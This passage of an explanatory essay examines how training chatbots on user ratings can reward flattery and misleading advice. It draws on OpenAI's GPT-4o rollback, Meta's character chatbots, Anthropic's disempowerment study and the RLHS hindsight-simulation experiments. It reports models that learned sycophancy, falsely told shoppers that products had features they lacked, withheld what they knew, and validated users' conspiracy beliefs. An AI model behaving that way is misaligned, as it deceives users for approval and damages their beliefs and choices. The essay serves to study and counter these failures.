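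In the final experiment, the model worked in customer service. Customers could read the conversation but not the database, which showed whether the model had made the change they wanted. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. The third reaction reader correctly recognised such thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days of training on customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. It also fell when the model was trained on true outcomes, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. The gap was clearest on airline tasks, where the models trained on true outcomes succeeded 35% of the time and those trained on customers' reactions 2%.

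## What have the makers of chatbots found in their own products?

Simulated users can show what a model might learn from feedback, but only the companies that run chatbots can see what real users click on and how a model changes after training on those clicks. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published some of this evidence. They chose what to disclose about their own products and sometimes give a conclusion without the supporting figures, though much of what they disclosed is unflattering.

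### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

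The most visible symptom was flattery. When a reporter for Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed the praise at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. OpenAI lists more worrying behaviour, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company had not wanted any of this, and Fortune pointed out that it had already written in its specification that the model should help users, not flatter them.

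The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including new ways to use feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which carries over information from a user's earlier conversations. One change was the extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. They had weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

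An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 points below a frank one, the starting model writes both equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that model has weight β = 0.1. After ideal training, the model flatters 12% of the time. One change that raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.1 would increase this to 27%. Three such changes would put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead, and the model would flatter 73% of the time. A team that tested each change separately would see only the increase to 27%.

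Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the update reports an experiment that could separate the causes, such as training the same model without the thumbs data. So when OpenAI partly blamed that data, it was making an informed guess based on its knowledge of the system.

OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days before the detailed one and gave a simpler explanation. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of OpenAI's model training, so the April update probably gave this feedback a new or larger role rather than using it for the first time. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI official who worked on model behaviour told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated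 user feedback.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and in the company's usual trial with a small number of users (an A/B test). But some of the staff who talk to each new model at length before its release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The testers were mainly concerned about the change in tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made this research part of the launch process. The company had to choose between favourable measurements and a few people's impressions, and it later called its decision to follow the measurements "the wrong call".

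The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A good result could mean that the answers had improved, or only that the model had learned to earn higher ratings. A test of accuracy, or of how readily the model agreed with users who were wrong, would have been more independent.

Users' ratings also differed from their public comments. Fortune describes people flooding social media with examples of the model's eager tone and their frustration with it. Neither the people who post complaints nor those who click on thumbs are a representative sample, but the same person could easily approve of one pleasant answer and grow tired of the tone after several more.

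OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. It reported that the update had done well in its tests and with users, but it later judged the model's behaviour unacceptable. This is good evidence that a model with a serious fault can pass a company's approval tests, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the fault.

The company promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the shorter post, it said it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help more with praise that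 becomes tiresome than with bad advice that the user never discovers, because she may stay satisfied for years.

### User signals after the rollback

Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), published in the Wall Street Journal that December, gave a fuller account of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. Notes by ziyunli, under the same title, quote the relevant passage. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI internally called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The article credits these signals with much of GPT-4o's popularity. But prerelease versions trained heavily on them did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning.

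If that is accurate, OpenAI saw users' approval of one of the world's most widely used models rise with little gain in correctness. But the evidence is thin, because the sources are unnamed and the quoted passage has no figures. A science test also would not measure clearer explanations or better-worded emails, and a lack of improvement does not mean that the model got worse.

Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some users had told the company they had never had anyone support them before. OpenAI said that users had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback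 had shaped its newer models. Those models let users adjust settings such as warmth and enthusiasm.

These customers were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Their attachment shows how much people can value a warm model, but it doesn't show that they want one that misleads them. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it. If that is a share of all ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, it amounts to roughly 800,000 people.

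Competition gave OpenAI a reason to pay more attention to what users like. In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as Google caught up. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference held by Fortune (2025) that the code red would make the company focus. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that in his memo Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena.

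Tangermann interprets the memo as a push for engagement, even if that means more sycophancy. The quoted phrase is too vague to establish that. Better use of user signals could mean giving clicks more weight, or correcting for the clicks that reward flattery.

OpenAI also uses outside contractors to help keep later models from being excessively agreeable, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, a Czech article based on reporting by 404 Media. The contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, grade both single answers and whole conversations, and describe the weaknesses. They also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but admits that the software can miss some.

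This arrangement gives the contractors more context than InstructGPT's contractors had, and they still judge answers in which they have no personal stake. The drawback is that strangers read conversations about people's health, work and relationships.

OpenAI has also revised its written principles. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, one of the five values in the newer version is to facilitate human agency. The newer version also says the model should check with a user who might not endorse their own request on reflection. These are goals, and the specification in force in April 2025 also had a rule against flattery.

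### Meta's social chatbots

Meta has given the most specific account of why clicks make a poor reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users create the characters and chat with them, mostly for entertainment and company. The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all). After the public launch in July 2024, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

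The main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained smaller models to predict what a real user would do after each reply, such as giving it a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals largely matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better. But the team found four biases that made the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

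| What the team noticed about the signals | What training could reward instead of a good reply |
|---|---|
| Users often skip the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when pleasantries are common | Flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image requests | Signs of a popular activity |
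| Predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier | A good mood before the reply |

The bias against clarifying questions matters most for advice. The most useful question a chatbot could ask the traveller is whether both flights are on one ticket, but she would probably give her thumbs-up to the answer that follows. A model trained on her clicks could learn to skip the question and guess. In Meta's separate experiment with heart reactions, training did lead to fewer follow-up questions and more goodbyes.

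The twelfth version failed, even though the reward model based on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, based on conversations with testers and staff, did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the eleventh version had raised depth by 18.2%. The model had also started using far more emojis. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

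Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason not to train directly on predicted clicks, but they do not say that they trained the twelfth version that way. The result shows that a model can overfit a learned reward, but not that thumbs-ups caused the failure.

The team decided to use the predictions only to help rank replies. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Users' clicks still influence training, but less strongly than they would through reinforcement learning. Ranking can only pick from replies the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores highest.

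Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted their choices in live chats from that period 61% of the time. For live chats from the next three batches of data, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 51%, which is no better than guessing. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the data and the difficulty of judging live chats. A company that kept optimizing against an old reward model could serve preferences that its raters no longer express.

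Another experiment suggests that fixing bias inside the reward model may not be enough. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They believe the language model was copying the style of the earlier conversation. Or the reward model may have given higher scores to a cheerful tone, and emojis came with it. In either case, hedges might still disappear even if a developer prevents the reward model from scoring them.

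The engaging model did worse on standard tests than the model it came from. The seventh version scored 79.5% on MMLU, compared with 83.6% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On hard mathematics problems, the score fell from 68.0% to 50.5%, and on a test of basic programming, from 86.0% to 66.6%. Scores on other tests fell by less. This version predates the public launch, so mass user feedback cannot explain the losses. Training a model mainly on casual chat could weaken its mathematics whatever reward it used, and the paper has no control that would separate the effect of the chat data from that of the reward.

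The main qualities the team tracked included unnecessary refusals, preachy tone, emojis and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy or dependence. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. People who chat for fun may want a cheerful companion and be glad to spend more time with it. Engagement figures cannot distinguish them from people who would prefer to stop.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

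In a study published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked directly for harm to users in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

They consider a conversation disempowering if it gives a person inaccurate beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each problem:

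- Reality distortion potential: the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having the AI write every message to a romantic partner and sending them word for word.

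These categories overlap with reliance but are not the same. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS. Following an expert's advice doesn't count either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with the person's values. The researchers treat heavy dependence on the AI as a separate factor that may increase the risk of disempowerment, and conversations with stronger signs of dependence did show more potential for it.

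Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for each of the other two kinds was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

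When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and much less often by inventing facts. In some of the severe cases, it told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them, or agreed that they were prophets. The users generally sought this validation and built on it as the conversation went on.

In 0.048% of conversations, the study found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had taken an action they regretted or that did not reflect their values. Some people had sent a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

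The classifications are approximate. Over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so the AI could often have confused mild cases with moderate ones and still reached that figure.

### What users' thumbs reward

Sharma and colleagues tested whether users liked these conversations by using a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each category, they compared the share of positive ratings with the share across the whole sample.

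| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe potential for distortion | Signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

In the right-hand column, users gave low ratings when a conversation showed that they had acted or judged against their values. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one sign of such conflict, and people who express regret are likely to be unhappy with the conversation. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Training a model on these ratings would therefore discourage the harm that users noticed but reward the model for harm they missed.

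The comparison does not establish that distortion caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, not to the reply that contained the problem. Nobody showed the same users a more careful reply to see which they would rate higher. People also tend to leave conversations they dislike, so the users who stay for the long exchanges in which these patterns develop may be mostly satisfied ones. The pattern did hold within every subject area that the team checked, so a tendency to give more thumbs-ups in conversations about relationships cannot fully explain it.

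Cheng and colleagues fill part of this gap with experiments that randomly assigned people to agreeable or disagreeable replies. Their participants rated replies for a study, while Claude's users rated conversations they had chosen to have. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses but suggest the same conclusion.

In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also increased over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, because it was gradual and other things were changing too. For example, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about them may also have become a smaller part of the feedback, leaving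 personal conversations with a larger share.

### A test of the preference model

Companies do not have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic trains its preference models (its name for reward models) to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. This could cancel out users' liking for distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one such model, the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could be disempowering, and kept the 360 that most often produced such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which were disempowering.

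Picking the preference model's top-scoring reply from a larger set of these candidates made little difference to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The model did not strongly favour disempowering replies, although users' raw thumbs ratings might suggest it would. But it did not reliably favour the alternatives either, and sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available.

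Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the human preferences behind the model may explain this, because people tend to like such replies in the short term. They also found that the AI judge was inconsistent, sometimes giving different verdicts on replies with the same advice because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". Random mistakes by the judge could hide a real preference in either direction. The prompts were also deliberately unusual, so the result is weak evidence about everyday conversations.

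Choosing among 32 replies is also much weaker than reinforcement learning. Claude 2's preference model had reduced sycophancy in a similar test, but Claude 2 still became more sycophantic in some ways during reinforcement learning. So a preference model that looks neutral in this kind of test could still make a model either more or less disempowering in full training.

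## Does it help to ask for ratings after the outcome is known?

Claude's users gave low ratings to conversations in which they regretted what they had done, so people do mark down some bad advice after seeing its results. But most ratings are given before the outcome is known. When the traveller rates the answer "Yes, 70 minutes is plenty", she doesn't yet know whether she will catch her second flight, so her rating depends partly on her prediction that she will. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings rewards a model for making users' predictions too optimistic. They propose showing raters the outcome first. Because real outcomes can take months, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice is hard to justify, they simulate the outcomes.

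### The forecast inside a rating

The argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what she now believes and intends to do. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a particular television really has 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). U(s, z) is how well things go on average for someone who acts on z when the world is s. Then, slightly simplified:

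foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

Here b(s | z) is what the user believes about the world after the conversation. P(s) is what a world model, a system that predicts outcomes, estimates without using the conversation. Advice can raise either value by leading the user to a better choice, but it can also raise the foresight value by making a bad choice look good.

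Lang and colleagues analysed a different problem, in which the rater could not see everything the AI had done. Here, a shopper may read everything a chatbot writes and still misjudge the product that will arrive.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on shopping, and they score each shopper's decision by a fixed rule:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature she needs
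- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price she paid

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

Now suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she leaves without buying one, for a score of 0. A dishonest one tells her that the cheapest set has 8K resolution. If she believes this with probability q, she expects a score of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1), or 2q − 1. The lie therefore has a higher foresight value than the truth whenever she thinks it more likely true than not. At 90% belief, for example, its foresight value is 0.8. Once she learns that the set she bought isn't 8K, the score is −1, however convincing the chatbot was.

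### How the training works

Each round of the method has five steps:

1. A simulated customer with one essential requirement asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of prices and eight features per product, with some features left unspecified. The customer sees the prices at most.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution she needs.
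4. The customer compares her experience with that at a second shop and picks the service she prefers.
5. The chatbot trains on these choices, either through a reward model and reinforcement learning or through direct preference optimization.

Training on immediate ratings skips the third step. In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B stood in for users, making purchases and giving ratings, and also served as the world model. Neither kind of training used human ratings. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of task and trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

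In one test, a customer needed an 8K television, and none of the three on offer had that resolution. The Llama-2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none did.

Reinforcement learning on immediate ratings brought Llama-2's average satisfaction score to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility (their score under the rule above) fell to −0.71. Because no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. The simulated customer had instructions to give the lowest mark for misleading information, but these didn't help because it could not tell that the information was misleading. With hindsight ratings, average utility reached 0.18 and satisfaction was 0.41. The pattern was the same when the team trained Llama-3 to recommend restaurants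 and online courses.

In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the effects of training on immediate ratings. The table shows how often Llama-3 told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
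| The feature was unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggest that the model had stopped reporting what it could work out about the products, rather than becoming much more confused about them.

Training also made misleading half-truths, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, more harmful to customers. A reply containing one was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards. This result is less certain than the figures in the table because an AI judge identified the half-truths, and people who labelled such replies often disagreed with one another.

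Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots only on shopping but also gave them general tests. On questions from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3 scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training on hindsight ratings. On a second set of tests of made-up content, the corresponding averages were 44%, 43% and 50%. Hindsight training therefore did no harm on these tests and may have helped, while training on immediate ratings clearly lowered the HaluEval score but barely changed the average on the second set.

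### Two hundred shoppers

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3 on 200 people in the United States, 100 per version. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios with a fixed requirement. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and it gave replies the team had generated beforehand. They then bought something or left, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which was used to calculate the regret rate.

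| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so a company that looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. These first ratings correlated with how good people's purchases were for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but the correlation was not statistically significant for the other chatbot. That is what one would expect if training had raised the other chatbot's ratings without improving its advice.

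The differences are large, but the effective sample is smaller than the number of participants. Everyone who used the same chatbot in the same scenario drew on the same prepared replies, so the study compares ten scripts with ten others. The statistical tests, however, appear to treat the participants as independent. This is less of a concern because the hindsight version did consistently better when the team plotted the scenarios separately. Participants also spent none of their own money, and the study assigned them the requirement that determined whether their purchase was a mistake.

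The experiment cannot separate the benefit of hindsight from the benefit of telling raters the truth. In this shop, the outcome is whether the product has a listed feature, so showing raters the outcome also tells them some of the facts about the product. A company with a complete product table could show it to raters and skip the simulation. Hindsight would be more useful for advice that nobody can check by looking it up, such as whether to accept a job, but those outcomes are much harder to simulate.

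### Errors in the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model need not be accurate. If its input excludes the conversation, the chatbot's claims cannot bias its predictions. Random errors then weaken the training signal without reversing it. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that an unsuitable television is suitable with probability e. A lie that sells the television receives an average reward of 2e − 1, which is less than the 0 for an honest answer as long as e is below one half.

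To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. After reinforcement learning, Llama-2 gave its customers an average utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger world model and −0.71 with immediate ratings. This is encouraging, though checking a television's resolution is easy to simulate.

Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. Hiding the conversation from the world model stops the chatbot from influencing the prediction for a given purchase, but the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the world model always overestimates one brand, the chatbot can earn better ratings by steering customers towards that brand. A world model that underestimates how often flights run late would reward advice to book tight connections.

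The simulated customer can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues checked theirs on ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are few. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. The participants also seem to have chosen without seeing any outcome, and if so, the check is little evidence about hindsight ratings.

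*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to find such errors by comparing simulations with real conversations. Several simulators, built on different models, replay a conversation from a written description of the user. A judge notes where the simulated user behaved differently from the real one, and another model revises the description. The paper calls the judge's notes "hindsight feedback", but they don't involve ratings. This method can make a simulated user behave more like the real one in conversation, but it doesn't test whether the simulated consequences of advice would happen.

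### Luck

Good advice sometimes turns out badly. Suppose one chatbot recommends a connection that travellers make 90% of the time, and another recommends one that they make 80% of the time. A rater sees one simulated trip for each. In 18% of cases only the better advice succeeds, and in 8% only the worse advice does. In the other 74%, the two trips end the same way, and the rater must choose on some other basis.

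If she splits those ties evenly, the better advice wins 55% of the time, and training can amplify this weak preference. But if she breaks ties by tone, and the worse advice always sounds more confident, the worse advice wins 82% of the time. Knowing the outcomes removes the benefit of false confidence only when they differ. A simulator could reduce this problem by running each trip many times and showing the rater how often it succeeded, which is impossible with a real trip.

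Rare harms are harder to deal with. Most people who skip one dose of a medicine may feel fine the next day, and they could honestly give high ratings to a chatbot that told them not to worry. Williams and colleagues' model learned to leave out the risks in this way, because its simulated users gave their ratings after learning the outcome, which happened to be good.

### Mistakes that users never discover

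Liang and colleagues' main method gives raters only partial hindsight, because real customers learn about the product they bought but not about the others. They report a case in which this went wrong. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that only A met her requirement, and she bought it.

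Under the utility rule, she scored 0.81 when she could have scored 1. But the dishwasher did have adjustable racks, so learning the outcome would not have lowered her rating. The team also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater full information about the outcome. That could reveal the omission, but few people get such information about their own decisions.

Customers who buy nothing learn even less about whether the chatbot was right. If it wrongly tells a customer that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, she leaves without buying one, so no delivery shows her the mistake. Hindsight ratings therefore penalize false encouragement more reliably than false discouragement. How much this matters depends on how customers rate visits that end without a purchase. If they rate such visits well, a model could learn to discourage people too often, as Williams and colleagues' booking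 model did when its tool failed.

Users do not always recognize bad advice, even after a bad outcome. In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and often acted on them. The consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, yet most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret. Someone who has lost a friend after confronting an imagined conspirator may take the loss as further proof of the conspiracy, and would presumably rate the chatbot as highly as before.

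Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time, but they tested neither. Check-ins would reveal regrets that people would not report on their own. They would be less useful with people who still believe what the chatbot told them, unless someone compared those users' answers with independent evidence.

### Waiting for slow outcomes

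Many consequences take longer to appear than any company wants to wait. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead. When she compares two chatbots, the later consequences can change the difference in their total value by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each step counts than the one before. Suppose each step is a month, each month's reward is between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The total reward then can't exceed 10. A rater who has seen 10 months of consequences could still be wrong by as much as 3.1 points, but after 50 months the possible error is below 0.05. The proof shows that hindsight works if the rater sees the consequences over a long enough period, which could mean years for advice about a career or a marriage. It also assumes that she observes the consequences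 correctly.

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, points out that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. Ratings from a single session are easier to collect and more plentiful. After its flattering update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure this.

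Advertisers and online shops have worked on the problem of delayed outcomes for longer. One difficulty is that a missing outcome can look like a bad one. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product next week, so a system trained tomorrow would count the click as a failure. *DMRL* (2026) lists several methods that correct for this delay. With advice, a missing outcome would often look like a good one, because a traveller who hasn't complained may not have flown yet.

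A second approach is to predict the long-term outcome from earlier signals. Netflix does this in a recommendation system built on a language model. According to *GenRec* (2026), long-term measures are too noisy and delayed to train on, so the company uses past data to estimate how strongly each kind of early engagement correlates with long-term satisfaction. It then gives more weight in training to the kinds with stronger correlations.

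Such estimates can fail once a system starts to optimize for them, as Meta found when its chatbot learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. *DCEO* (2026), a method for shopping searches, tries to avoid relying on correlation alone. It learns a score for each product by estimating how much changes in users' combined scores cause changes in the long-term objective. *CALMRec* (2026), a recommendation system, requires a minimum level of delayed satisfaction regardless of how much weight it gives to clicks. A chatbot company could set a similar minimum without deciding exactly how to weigh thumbs-ups against later regret.

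These systems recommend films and products, and lasting satisfaction with those is close to what the customer wanted. For advice, a measure of long-term satisfaction would miss poor answers given to people like the dishwasher buyer, who never learn what a better answer would have been.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do after the conversation, such as returning an item, cancelling a booking or repeating a request. A customer may politely thank a chatbot that has failed her and still send back the wrong shoes. She may also be acting on a failure that she could not have seen when she gave her rating. However, these actions come after a delay, and they can be misleading because some people keep an unsuitable item to avoid the trouble of returning it. Kongsilp has not tested whether a model could keep learning from such actions over a long period. Where a company can check the outcome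 itself, it could also reward the model for a good choice without asking for a rating.

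## Can training reward the quality of the user's decision?

Hindsight ratings still depend on whether a person is pleased once she knows the outcome. A company could instead score the model on what the traveller believes or does after reading an answer, and ignore what she thinks of it. If the answer leaves her almost certain that 70 minutes is enough, and it isn't, the model gets a low score however much she liked the answer.

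### Scoring a belief

The standard tool for this is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecast the best average score when it matches the true probability. A common example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. The score is 0 if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot is 60% sure that the traveller's two flights use the same terminal, and it is right about such things 60% of the time. The table shows the score for different beliefs its answer might leave her with.

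| Her forecast of "same terminal" | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 |

If the chatbot sounds certain and she forecasts 99%, it scores −1.85 on average. If it conveys its doubt and she forecasts 60%, it scores −0.67, so the reward favours honesty. A simpler reward, equal to the probability she gave to the truth without the logarithm, would favour sounding certain, because a forecast of 99% would score 0.60 on average and a forecast of 60% only 0.52. Leng and colleagues' linear correction to reward scores has the same weakness, since it favours stating a confidence of 0 or 1.

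Most uses of scoring rules in training grade a probability that the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, contrasts these rules with the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. A score for the reader's belief also depends on how the reader interprets the model's words. If readers understand "fairly likely" as 80%, a model that is 60% sure will score better with a weaker phrase.

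The same feature means that the reward favours accurate beliefs in the user, even if dishonest statements produce them. If the traveller habitually subtracted 20 percentage points from any confidence level a chatbot gave her, a chatbot with 60% confidence would score best by stating 80%.

### Passages that lead to good forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned this idea into a training method. Ideally, they would have rewarded the results of people's real decisions, but it is hard to trace how what someone learned from a passage affected a later decision, so they rewarded forecasts instead. They define a model as linguistically calibrated for a given reader if its passages enable her to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

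They trained Llama 2 7B using questions and answers from a trivia collection called TriviaQA. Another language model first turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the subject. Training then had two stages:

1. **Learning to express doubt.** For each of 10,000 requests, the model wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how many of the eight made each claim. The model then learned to imitate these merged paragraphs.
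2. **Learning from forecasts.** On 40,000 other questions, the model wrote a paragraph and a reader used it to forecast the answer to the original question. The reward was the log of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

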